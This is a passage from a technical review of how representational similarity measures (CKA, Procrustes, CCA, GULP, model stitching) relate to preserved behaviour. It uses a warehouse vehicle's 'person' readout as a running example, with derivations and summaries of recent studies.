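| CCA | 0.22 |

The behavioural measures mostly agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.85. The representational measures agreed less, at 0.58, so the choice of representational measure affects the conclusion more than the choice of behavioural measure does.

Much of the success of Procrustes distance and CKA may come from the easy task of telling trained models from untrained ones. The two kinds of model behave very differently, and these measures were among the best at distinguishing them. Procrustes distance separated them by an average of 3.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for linear regression. Regression does badly here because it is so flexible that it can predict an untrained network's activations quite well from a trained network's. Bo and colleagues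 note that they did not fully explore finer differences, such as a change of seed. The warehouse operator is comparing two trained networks, and for models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, Ding and colleagues found a CCA-based measure slightly better than Procrustes distance.

Bo and colleagues also trained a new readout for every model, and Ding and colleagues trained new probes. Their probe and readout results therefore measure what can be decoded from each model, not whether a frozen readout still works.

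### One function, many geometries

Correlations below 1 are partly unavoidable, because a network's function does not determine its internal geometry. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network computes hidden activations h = W₁x from an input x, then outputs W₂h. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged, as does reordering the neurons.

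The hidden activations are now Qh, so the dot product between the activations for two inputs changes from hᵢᵀhⱼ to hᵢᵀQᵀQhⱼ. Unless Q is a rotation or reflection, with or without uniform scaling, this generally changes the Gram matrix and therefore the CKA score. In the example of the four warehouse images, retraining tripled the second neuron's response, which lowered CKA to 0.62. If the next layer divides its weight on that neuron by three, the network's outputs are unchanged.

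Braun and colleagues worked out the full set of weights that fit a given training set equally well. The set is so large that they could choose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. They also moved through the set at random, which changed the weights but not the outputs. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden layer and then held fixed soon became inaccurate. A frozen readout can therefore fail even when retraining has not changed the network's outputs.

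Two networks can also compute different functions and still get a perfect similarity score. If training changes only the output weights W₂, the network's function changes but its hidden layer doesn't, so every similarity measure that compares hidden layers gives a perfect score.

This raises the question of why separately trained networks so often look alike. Braun and colleagues considered three pressures that might force networks towards one geometry. Good performance on new data does not do so, and neither does resistance to noise in the inputs. Resistance to noise in the weights does. A small error in W₂ gets multiplied by the hidden activations, and an error in W₁ gets multiplied by W₂. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error is therefore proportional to

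‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where H is the table of hidden activations. All the networks that make this sum as small as possible while still fitting the data have the same Gram matrix. Any two of them have a CKA of 1 and differ only by a rotation or reflection of the activations, which is still enough to break a frozen readout.

The proofs cover only linear networks, but the researchers found similar freedom in a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer on any training image. They produced the elephants by deliberate optimisation, and ordinary training may favour solutions with small weights, so retraining won't necessarily change the activations this much.

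*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports different geometries in networks that had trained normally. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state from each step to the next. The researchers trained 2,880 of them on each of three tasks, varying the design, activation function, size, regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and seed. In one task, the network had to remember the latest signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels, which makes eight possible memories.

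All the networks learned the task well, but SVCCA grouped them by design and activation function, and CKA gave a similar grouping. The researchers then looked for fixed points, which are states that the network stays in if nothing disturbs it. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each memory, with unstable ones between them that directed activity from one memory to another. Graphs of these points and the transitions between them were very similar across designs, so the networks shared a method that SVCCA and CKA did not reveal.

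In another task, where the network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, SVCCA could score a trained and an untrained network as more alike than two trained networks with different activation functions. The fixed-point method has limits too. It requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded up to 10% of the networks in the memory task. In the signal-adding task, even the graphs differed by activation function.

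### Equal scores for differently organised networks

Networks can also get the same scores when their neurons work differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of the networks, an extra term in the training objective pulled together neurons that preferred the same digit, and many neurons came to specialise in one digit. In the ordinary networks, a typical neuron responded to several digits. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate.

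The researchers trained 20 networks of each kind and compared them all with ordinary networks. CKA averaged 0.976 for both groups. RSA averaged 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the specialised ones, and a Procrustes score averaged 0.950 and 0.941. None of these differences was statistically significant. Another measure treats each neuron as a point, located by its responses to the inputs, and compares the shapes of the two networks' clouds of points. This score fell from 0.958 for the ordinary networks to 0.502 for the specialised ones.

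CKA and Procrustes distance could hardly have detected specialisation itself, because a rotation can turn specialised neurons into neurons with mixed responses without changing either score. The difference does not matter to someone who only wants to decode the digit, since a linear readout can undo the rotation. But the two groups also behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks were 31.8% accurate and the specialised ones 28.2%, a small but statistically significant gap.

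Bertram and colleagues then asked how much of a neural population a high score describes. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, they compared small samples of neurons with the full population. RSA and CKA were close to their maximum with 5% of the neurons, even when the sample was random. They also stayed high when the sample came from a few clusters of similar neurons. The accuracy of a classifier that labels each stimulus by its nearest neighbours depended more on which neurons were sampled. In one set of recordings from the visual cortex, it fell from 0.80 with a broad sample to 0.20 with a clustered one.

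### Similar layers with different answers

Two networks can disagree about an image even when their activations for it differ no more than usual. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) found this in image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. Earlier work had suggested that such robust networks all converge on nearly the same solution.

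On ImageNet, the last hidden layers of more robust networks were more alike according to CKA, Procrustes distance, nearest neighbours and a measure based on topology, but the networks' predictions agreed less often. For the most robust networks, the researchers then separated the images on which two networks agreed from those on which they disagreed. CKA, Procrustes distance and the topological measure gave higher similarity for the images with disagreement. The nearest-neighbour score was lower for those images, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

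The two groups contain different pictures, which alone can affect a score, so the gap need not mean that disagreement makes layers more alike. It does show that networks with similar layers can give different answers. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer. When they replaced it with a new linear classifier trained on the same activations, most pairs of networks agreed more often. The hidden layers contained the information needed for agreement, but the original classifiers had used it differently.

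The rise in similarity on ImageNet only partly carried over to smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-category subset of ImageNet, only the nearest-neighbour score was significantly correlated with robustness for ordinary images. The result about classifiers still matters to the warehouse operator because, if retraining adjusts the "person" readout along with the rest of the network, the vehicle's decisions can change while the layer beneath the readout scores almost 1.

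### Similarity relative to what a reader can use

These results can seem contradictory, because similar layers sometimes go with similar behaviour and sometimes don't. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, offer an account of how the two are related. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations of the same input, and let T be the correct answer to some task. The representations are functionally similar for that task if neither adds anything about T once the other is known:

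I(Z₂; T | Z₁) = I(Z₁; T | Z₂) = 0

Here I(A; B | C) is the information A provides about B once C is known. Representational similarity is the same condition with the whole input in place of T.

Representations that are similar in this strict sense are functionally similar for every task whose answer depends only on the input. Functional similarity on a task does not imply strict similarity, because two networks can keep the same information about the task while discarding different details of the input. Similarity on a detailed task does imply similarity on any coarser version of it. If two layers carry the same information about whether an image shows a person, a pallet or a forklift, they carry the same information about whether it shows a person. But if the detailed task only distinguishes pallets from forklifts, similarity on it does not establish that the layers carry the same information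 about people.

Information in this sense counts even if it is too scrambled for any practical readout to extract. Almudévar and Ortega therefore limit the observer to a chosen family of maps, such as rotations or all linear maps with an offset. Their similarity score is the share of one representation's variance that the best map in the family can predict from the other. They compute it in both directions and keep the lower value. Allowing more maps can never lower the score, so two layers that are far apart under rotations alone can be identical once stretching and skewing are also allowed.

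Tests of the theory covered 58 trained image networks and 12,459 comparisons between layers. Functional similarity was measured by feeding one network's activations through a small trained map into the later layers of another, then comparing the resulting accuracy with the second network's own. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that the resulting accuracy was more than 95% of the second network's own. Many pairs with low representational similarity also passed this 95% threshold, as the theory allows. In fully connected networks, CKA closely followed the score for rotation with uniform scaling (R² = 0.94), RSA followed it nearly as closely (0.91), and SVCCA followed it less closely (0.65). The experiments did not include Transformers or language models.

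The guarantee applies to exact similarity, and it assumes that the reader can apply one of the permitted maps before using the activations. A frozen readout can't do this and must use the activations unchanged. In the two-neuron layer whose neurons swapped places, the old activations were (3, 1) with a person and (1, 2) without, and the new ones were (1, 3) and (2, 1). The similarity score is 1 if reflections are allowed, but −3 if the activations must be left unchanged, which is worse than predicting the new layer's average activations every time.

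## What a high score implies about a single concept

Almudévar and Ortega proved their guarantee for exactly similar layers, so it rarely applies to a retrained network. The operator needs to know how much the representation of "person" could have changed when the score is 0.95, or even 0.999.

### Similarity as average agreement between readouts

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show that several similarity measures also describe how well readouts of the two layers agree. They start with a task, written as a list z of n target values, one for each input. For "person", z could be 1 for each photograph with a person and −1 for each of the others. For the old network, they choose the readout weights w that maximise

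(1/n) zᵀXw − (b/2)‖w‖²

The first term is larger when the readout's outputs Xw match the targets. The second penalizes large weights, and b sets the strength of the penalty. The best weights are Xᵀz / (nb). For a yes-or-no concept, these weights point along the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which is the simplest kind of concept direction.

The readout's outputs are proportional to Kz, where K = XXᵀ is the old network's Gram matrix. A readout fitted to the new network for the same task has outputs proportional to Lz, where L is the new network's Gram matrix. The dot product of the two output vectors, zᵀKLz, measures how well the readouts agree.

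If each input's target is drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1, the average agreement is Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the numerator of linear CKA. Dividing by the geometric mean of the two networks' average agreements with themselves gives CKA. Linear CKA is therefore the normalised average agreement between the two networks' best readouts over random tasks. If the penalty applies to the size of the outputs instead of the weights, the same calculation gives the average squared canonical correlation.

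In the four-image example, the agreement is 256 on the lighting task, 144 on the "person" task and 0 on the two remaining independent tasks, which neither layer can decode. These sum to 400, the numerator of the CKA score. The two readouts for the "person" task differ only in scale. CKA is only 0.62 because the new layer represents people much more strongly, relative to lighting, than the other layer does.

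Two networks can also agree well on average over many tasks without agreeing at all on one of them, such as "person." Random tasks differ from real concepts because they assign unrelated targets even to two nearly identical photographs. Harvey and colleagues sketch a version in which similar inputs tend to have similar targets, but that version still averages over tasks.

They also derive the worst case. Over all tasks z of length 1, the lowest possible agreement is the smallest eigenvalue of

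(KL + LK) / 2

The lowest agreement across all decoding tasks can never be positive for centred activations, so it cannot give the operator a useful guarantee. When a task gives every input the same target, both networks output zero, so the lowest agreement is at most zero even if the networks are identical. A useful worst case would have to exclude tasks that could not be decoded from the old layer.

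Procrustes distance has a looser connection to readouts. Scale both tables to size 1, let d be the Procrustes distance between them, and let D² be the average squared difference between the two readouts' outputs over random tasks. Harvey and colleagues prove that

d⁴ / R ≤ D² ≤ (4d² − d⁴) / R

where R is the participation ratio of the difference between the two scaled Gram matrices, computed from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees a small average difference between readouts. The reverse holds only if R is small. When the networks differ slightly in very many directions, the Procrustes distance can be large although the average readout has barely changed. Procrustes distance is thus the stricter measure, but this result too concerns the average task.

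### Losing a concept at a score of 0.999

Suppose the operator tests both networks on 10,000 photographs, 100 of which contain people. The old layer has eleven uncorrelated directions. Ten have variance 1 and represent things like lighting and shelving, and the eleventh represents "person". The activation along the eleventh is about 3.2 when a photograph contains a person and 0 when it doesn't. This response is large and perfectly reliable, but its variance is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 3.2² ≈ 0.1 because people appear in 1% of the photographs.

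After retraining, the first ten directions are unchanged, but the eleventh responds to wet floors instead of people. Wet floors, like people, appear in 100 photographs, and only one photograph contains both, so the new signal has the same variance as the old one and is uncorrelated with it.

In a second retraining, the eleventh direction still responds to people but with the opposite sign, so its activation is −3.2 when a person is present. The table compares the AUC of both readouts in the two cases. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking.

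| | "Person" replaced by wet floors | "Person" reversed in sign |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 10 / 10.01 = 0.999 | 1 |
| Procrustes cosine | 10 / 10.1 = 0.990 | 1 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 10 / 11 = 0.909 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% cut | 1 | 1 |
| Refitted readout, AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Frozen readout, AUC | 0.5 | 0 |

In the wet-floor case, the new layer has lost all linear information about people, yet CKA falls by only 0.001 and SVCCA doesn't fall at all. The ten strong directions hold 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA's 99% cutoff removes the "person" direction from the old layer and the "wet floor" direction from the new one before the layers are compared. CCA gives the lowest score, but only because the layer has so few directions.

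The frozen readout's overall accuracy is also misleading. It still classifies 98% of the photographs correctly, even though it now misses 99 of the 100 people and raises 99 false alarms over wet floors.

The losses in CKA and the Procrustes cosine match the weights the two measures give to a weak direction. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) confirmed this pattern in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* by replacing single principal components with noise of equal variance in recordings from five experiments with monkeys. Reporting the scores as angles makes small losses easier to notice. In the wet-floor case, the angle is 2.6 degrees for CKA and 8.1 degrees for Procrustes.

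Cloos and colleagues also started from random numbers and adjusted them until their similarity to a brain recording was close to 1. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots on a screen. Even when the artificial data had a CKA near 1 with the recording, a decoder trained on those data was less accurate at identifying which feature the monkey was attending to than one trained on the recording. The score needed to recover most of this kind of information also depended on the measure, ranging from less than 0.5 to almost 1 for a single set of recordings.

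These losses resemble the one in the BERT deletion test, where CKA stayed high while a probe lost much of its accuracy. The sign reversal is a different problem because it loses no information.

### A perfect score with a failed readout

The old readout detects a person when the activation along the eleventh direction is above 1.6. After the reversal, the activation is 0 for an empty aisle and −3.2 for an occupied one, so the readout never detects a person. It is still 99% accurate because 99% of the photographs contain nobody, but a refitted readout would be 100% accurate.

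Reversing one direction in a layer is a reflection, and reflections don't change RSA, nearest-neighbour scores or any of the measures in the table. No threshold can rule out such a reversal, because a layer and its reflection already get the highest possible score.

Ordinary retraining can reverse a direction. When two neurons swap places, the direction "first neuron minus second neuron" changes sign, which is why the readout failed in the two-neuron layer. Such reorderings are one reason Kornblith and colleagues want measures to ignore reflections.

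If the new network started from the old weights, its neurons should still correspond to the old ones, and the operator can compare the tables without rotating either. After the reversal, the cosine between the unrotated tables is (10 − 0.1) / 10.1 = 0.98, which is no longer perfect but is unlikely to alarm anyone.

### How high CKA must be to guarantee survival

Although a high average does not guarantee that any one task is preserved, if CKA is close enough to 1, the remaining difference is too small to have removed the concept. The threshold does not appear in any of the works discussed so far, but we can derive it from the definition of CKA.

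Let K̂ and L̂ be the centred Gram matrices of the old and new layers, each divided by its Frobenius norm, and let u be the concept's pattern over the n inputs, centred and scaled to length 1. Suppose the concept lies along one of the old layer's principal directions, so that K̂u = λu. Then λ is the variance along that direction divided by the square root of the sum of the squared variances along all the principal directions.

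1. Both matrices have size 1 and their dot product is CKA, so ‖K̂ − L̂‖² = 2(1 − CKA).
2. Multiplying a vector of length 1 by a matrix cannot produce a vector longer than the matrix's size. Therefore L̂u differs from λu by at most √(2(1 − CKA)).
3. If this limit is less than λ, L̂u cannot be zero. The new layer must then have a linear readout whose outputs, L̂u, correlate with the concept.

The condition in step 3 is equivalent to

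CKA > 1 − λ² / 2

In the wet-floor example, λ is 0.1 / √10.01 ≈ 0.032, so the threshold is about 0.9995. The actual score of 0.9990 is below it, which is consistent with the loss of the concept. The threshold can't be much lower, because if retraining deleted the "person" direction without adding anything, CKA would be √(1 − λ²), which also rounds to 0.9995.

Passing the threshold guarantees only that some correlation remains. For a stronger result, note that L̂u lies within √(2(1 − CKA)) of λu, which limits the angle between the readout's outputs and the concept. Their squared correlation is therefore at least

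1 − 2(1 − CKA) / λ²

In the example, a CKA of 0.9999 would guarantee a squared correlation of 0.80.

To apply the bound to other layers, let s be the concept's share of the layer's variance. Then λ² = PR·s², where PR is the layer's participation ratio. A similar argument gives a threshold of √(1 − s) for the Procrustes cosine, because a new layer without the concept can match at most a fraction 1 − s of the old layer's variance. The table gives thresholds for a layer with a PR of 10.

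| Concept's share of variance | CKA above which some correlation must remain | CKA that guarantees a squared correlation of 0.9 | Procrustes cosine above which some correlation must remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.949 |
| 5% | 0.9875 | 0.99875 | 0.975 |
| 1% | 0.9995 | 0.99995 | 0.995 |
| 0.1% | 0.999995 | 0.9999995 | 0.9995 |

In this layer, the operator's CKA of 0.95 guarantees nothing about "person" unless the concept has more than 10% of the variance.

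The bound covers only the tested inputs and a refitted readout. It can't cover the frozen readout, because the sign reversal breaks that readout while leaving CKA at 1. The bound also requires the standard form of CKA, since the debiased form changes the Gram matrices so that L̂u no longer corresponds to an actual readout. If the layer has more neurons than tested inputs, the guarantee is usually uninformative, because a linear readout can fit almost any labels on those inputs, including random ones.

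### A distance designed around prediction tasks

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) designed the *GULP* distance to bound how differently two layers can perform on any linear prediction task. For each layer, they fit a ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus c times the squared size of the weights. They define the distance as the largest difference between the two regressions' predictions across all tasks of limited size.

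The formula adds up the squared differences over a full set of independent tasks, as Harvey and colleagues' result implies. The sum is therefore an upper limit for each task, which is enough for the operator, though it is not the exact maximum.

The ridge penalty c determines how much a weak concept affects the GULP distance. If a direction has variance v after the layer's total variance has been scaled to 1, ridge regression recovers a fraction v / (v + c) of a target that lies along it. In the wet-floor example, v is about 0.01 and the GULP distance is √2 times this fraction, so a smaller penalty makes the loss of "person" more conspicuous. The distance is 0.014 for c = 1, 0.70 for c = 0.01 and 1.41 for c = 0.000001.

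However, a small penalty gives more weight to directions that contain only noise. If many of these changed during retraining, the distance would be large even if "person" had survived. Small penalties also require more data, because Boix-Adserà and colleagues' upper bound on the estimation error grows with 1/c³, where c is the penalty. At c = 0, the distance is equivalent to a CCA-based distance and has the same problem when neurons outnumber inputs.

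Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 image networks by giving 5,000 ImageNet photographs random numerical targets and fitting a ridge regression to each network. For every penalty they tried, GULP with the same penalty predicted differences between the regressions' outputs better than CKA, CCA or PWCCA did. In preliminary tests, GULP failed to predict differences between logistic regressions, which are a common choice for yes-or-no concepts. The GULP distance is also zero whenever one layer is a rotation or reflection of the other, so it cannot detect a sign reversal.

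### Why an important concept may have little variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that networks often do not give more variance to more important concepts, which makes all these thresholds more worrying. They trained small networks to answer two independent questions about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular entry was 1, and the hard question was whether an odd number of four other entries were 1. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new lists.

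The easy and hard features were equally important to the task, and the network computed each with a linear readout of its last hidden layer. *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained more than 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%. If the hard feature had its own principal direction, retraining could replace it with an unrelated signal of equal variance and CKA would still be at least 0.99.

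The network used the weak direction to answer the hard question. By moving the activations along it, Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answers to the hard question without affecting its answers to the easy one. Reversing the easy answers took a larger movement. When they kept only the layer's two strongest principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but answered the hard one at chance. The hard feature did not recover until they kept at least four components.

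Lampinen and colleagues found two main causes of the gap in variance between easy and hard features. One is that networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned earlier end up with more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To detect whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, for example, it can check for "either but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different patterns of activity, which spreads the variance over more directions. Training the hard feature first and also counting all the patterns relevant to it closed the gap.

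Rarity in the training data had a similar effect. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks had learned all of them perfectly. The same could happen to "person" in a network trained on warehouse photographs that mostly show empty aisles.

The operator has to measure the concept's share of variance in the network concerned, for example by predicting the activations from the "person" labels. They can't assume that "person" accounts for little variance just because it is complex or rare. In one experiment on residual image networks, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, even though colour was easier to learn. In another, hard features accounted for slightly more variance than easy ones when a common training method was combined with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons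 during training.

These differences in variance can also make unrelated networks look alike. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features. Two networks that computed the same kind of hard feature could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. In a related example from *Representation biases*, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

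### Scoring a chosen concept

The simplest way to make the score much more informative about people is to change the photographs. If half of them contained people, the same response of about 3.2 would have a variance of about 2.5 instead of 0.1, making "person" the strongest direction in the layer. Suppose the other ten directions still have variance 1 and wet floors still appear in 1% of the photographs. Replacing "person" with wet floors then gives a CKA of 0.78 instead of 0.999, and the score needed to guarantee that "person" survives falls from 0.9995 to 0.81. However, the score no longer describes ordinary warehouse traffic.

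The operator can choose a fixed task and measure agreement on it, as Harvey and colleagues suggest. Their formula zᵀKLz does this for one concept, and dividing it by the lengths of Kz and Lz gives a cosine. The operator can average the scores for several concepts but should also report the lowest, because the average could hide the loss of one concept.

Linear CKA can also compare a layer directly with the labels, using the layer's Gram matrix and a matrix that contains the product of the labels for every pair of inputs. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, prove that a sufficiently high score guarantees that an accurate predictor of those labels exists, under a condition on how unevenly the similarities are spread. A low score does not rule out an accurate predictor. When a concept lies along a principal direction, the score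 equals λ, which was only 0.032 in the example even though "person" was perfectly decodable. A change in the score is more useful than its level, and in the wet-floor case the score falls from 0.032 to 0.

A score computed with the right labels can still measure the wrong concept. Suppose people are more common in bright aisles, so the "person" labels have a 0.3 correlation with a strong lighting direction. The rest of the label pattern lies along the weak "person" direction, whose variance is a tenth as large. If retraining removes the weak direction, the cosine between Kz and Lz is still 0.95, because both readouts rely mostly on lighting. Penalising the size of the outputs instead of the weights removes the advantage of strong directions, and the score falls to 0.3. The operator could also compare photographs with and without people under the same lighting.

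*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) introduces a score that compares two systems on one classification at a time. For two categories, such as cats and dogs, the method finds the direction in each system that best separates the categories. It then correlates the images' positions along these directions, separately within each category. Two systems can classify every image correctly and still get a low score if they differ on which cats look most like dogs. In the warehouse, the score could reveal that the new network had become less certain about partly hidden people before it began to miss them.

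The method gave a correlation of about 0.57 between recordings from the visual areas of two monkeys, but an average of only 0.29 between 43 image networks and the monkeys. Each system was first reduced to its 25 strongest principal components to make the estimates stable. If "person" lies outside those 25, the method discards it, just as SVCCA can.

Kondapaneni and colleagues' method compares networks without needing labels. It describes each network's activations as a combination of visual concepts, with a coefficient for how strongly each concept is present in an image. A regression then predicts one network's coefficients from the other network's activations, and the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients for a concept is that concept's score. The method can reveal lost concepts that nobody thought to test for, but its set of concepts may not include one that corresponds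 to "person".

*Representation biases* casts doubt on whether better measures alone can solve the problem. Measures that ignore variance give noise as much weight as signal, and even a network trained to answer two questions has many directions that do not affect its answers. Measures based on chosen concepts require someone to know in advance which concepts matter. That is less of an obstacle for the warehouse operator, whose rule names the concept.

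A bigger obstacle is that none of these concept scores drops if the "person" direction reverses. Each score either fits a new readout or regression for the comparison or uses Gram matrices, which a reflection leaves unchanged. But the vehicle's old readout would no longer detect people.

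## Joining two networks to test whether their layers are interchangeable

All the scores so far compare tables of activations. Model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015, instead feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another and counts the resulting mistakes. In the warehouse, the sender would be the new network and the receiver the old one, whose later layers lead to the "person" readout. The test has four steps:

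1. Cut both networks at the same layer. Keep the sender's early layers and the receiver's later layers.
2. Freeze all of their weights.
3. Insert a small map between the two halves, usually a linear function with an offset, and train only the map.
4. Run test images through the joined network and compare its accuracy with that of the receiver's original network.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) calls the increase in error the stitching penalty. A penalty of 3% means three more mistakes per 100 images, which is easier to interpret than a drop in CKA from 0.9 to 0.8. The penalty can be negative if the sender's layers are better than the ones they replace.

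### What the map can do

Without a map, the test would fail even for two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. But a very flexible map could learn the task by itself, and the test would then succeed for any sender. Bansal and colleagues therefore used a map that applies the same linear function at every position in an image. As a check, they stitched an untrained sender into a trained receiver. The penalty was high at later layers but low at early ones, so a low penalty at an early layer is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

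The map's training objective also affects the result. In direct matching, the analyst chooses the map M that makes the sender's activations as close as possible to the receiver's on the same inputs, by minimising

‖AM − B‖

where A and B are the two tables of activations. Ordinary least squares solves this, and allowing only rotations and reflections gives the Procrustes map. In task-loss matching, the analyst runs the mapped activations through the receiver's later layers and adjusts the map until the final answers match the correct labels or the receiver's own answers.

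Direct matching penalises every difference in activations, including those that don't affect the later layers' output. Because task-loss matching penalises only differences that change the answer, its map may produce activations unlike any that the receiver normally processes.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó et al., 2021) compared the two methods on image networks trained from different seeds. In a 20-layer residual network, task-loss matching preserved nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most layers and 80% of it at the worst layer. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several.

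A small mismatch at the join can grow as it passes through the later layers. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, observed this with DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two large image models trained on different data with different objectives. Direct matching brought the activations very close together at the join, but the final activations still differed considerably, especially when the join was near the input.

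Task-loss matching had a different problem at early layers, because the training signal had to pass back through many frozen layers to reach the map. With the join after layer 2 of 24, the stitched network classified 25.1% of satellite images correctly. Accuracy rose to 51.7% when Mai and colleagues first trained the map to reproduce the receiver's final activations and then trained it on the task. A failed stitch may therefore mean only that training did not find a good map.

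They also inserted the same kind of map into each model on its own, to measure how much of the accuracy came from the map. At layer 22, these controls scored 69.9% and 68.9%, while the stitched networks scored 71.8% and 72.2%. The map alone does not explain the stitched networks' accuracy.

### When stitching and similarity scores disagree

Csiszárik and colleagues trained a map by task-loss matching, starting from the least-squares solution. During training, they used CKA to compare the mapped activations with the receiver's own activations at that layer. CKA fell as the stitched network's performance improved. Training was moving the map away from the closest overall match and towards one that suited the receiver's decision boundaries.

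They then stitched a network to itself with a map that initially left the activations unchanged, and trained the map to lower CKA while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy. By comparison, ordinary stitches between networks of this type trained from different seeds had an average CKA of 0.92.

A third experiment limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 directions. Maps trained on the task were more accurate than least-squares maps with the same number of directions, so the directions that the later layers need are not simply the ones with the most variance. A low-variance "person" direction creates the same difficulty for CKA.

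The two approaches are still mathematically connected. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity on which CKA is based, can be used to bound a stitched network's error. Because this is an upper bound, a stitch can still succeed when alignment is low.

### Networks trained in different ways

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks learn much the same representations. They trained pairs of networks with several designs on CIFAR-10, using different seeds, and could join each pair at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3%.

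Bansal and colleagues also compared an ordinary classifier with a self-supervised network, which learns its layers from unlabelled images and uses labels only to train a final linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, but the stitching penalty was never more than 3%. They concluded that the two networks differed mainly in directions that do not matter for classification. They argued that adding 1,000 neurons with random activations to a layer would lower CKA, whereas a stitching map could give those neurons zero weight.

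Networks trained on different tasks were only partly compatible. When the sender was trained only to separate animals from objects and the receiver to recognise all ten categories, the first half of the sender's layers worked as well in the receiver as the receiver's own, but the later layers did not.

Stitching can also show which of two layers is better. Stitching early layers trained on 25,000 images into a network trained on 10,000 improved that network. CKA can show only that layers differ. It fell as low as 0 in some layers between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images.

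### A successful join between layers with different information

The first doubts about this test came from joins that worked when they should have failed. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that a late layer of one small residual network could often replace a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. They suspected that the map between the layers was producing activations that differed from the receiving network's usual ones but led to similar answers.

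Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, stitched networks to themselves. In an 18-layer residual network with eight blocks, they used a map trained on the task to feed the last block's output back in after the first block. The network kept essentially all of its accuracy, but a detector trained to recognise unusual activations perfectly separated the mapped activations from normal ones.

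Task-loss matching rated a layer as most similar to itself in only 64% of cases for residual networks and 24% for Transformers. Direct matching always passed this test, and Balogh and Jelasity recommend it instead.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether two layers can be compatible when they carry different information, using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained the receiver to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so that colour did not predict the digit. They trained the sender to recognise the background colour and ignore the digit. They then trained the map on images in which each digit always had the same background colour.

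The receiving network was originally 97.8% accurate on these images. Replacing its early layers with those of the colour network raised accuracy to 99.9%. By the usual standard, the two networks were fully compatible, although one had learned shapes and the other colours.

In this experiment, the colour network's layers may still have carried some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues then removed the digits from the images. They also tried even less related pairs, and replaced the sender with random clusters of points, one for each category. The receiver's accuracy in the table is for its original task.

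| Sender | Receiver's original task | Inputs for the map | Receiver's accuracy | Best stitched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on plain colour patches | Greyscale digits | Colour patches | 99.0% | 100% |
| Network trained on photographs | Birdsong | Photographs in ten categories | 78.0% | 88.4% |
| Random clusters | ImageNet photographs | Random clusters | 76.1% | 100% |
| Network trained on photographs with altered textures | ImageNet photographs | Altered photographs | 76.1% | 49.2% |

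The last row shows that some joins fail. Accuracy on birdsong exceeded the receiver's only at the final layer, but the colour patches worked at every layer tested.

Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit network to itself with every label moved up by one, so that the correct answer for a 7 was "8". This also worked, especially at later layers. The map had learned to send one digit's activations to where another digit's activations normally lie in the receiving network.

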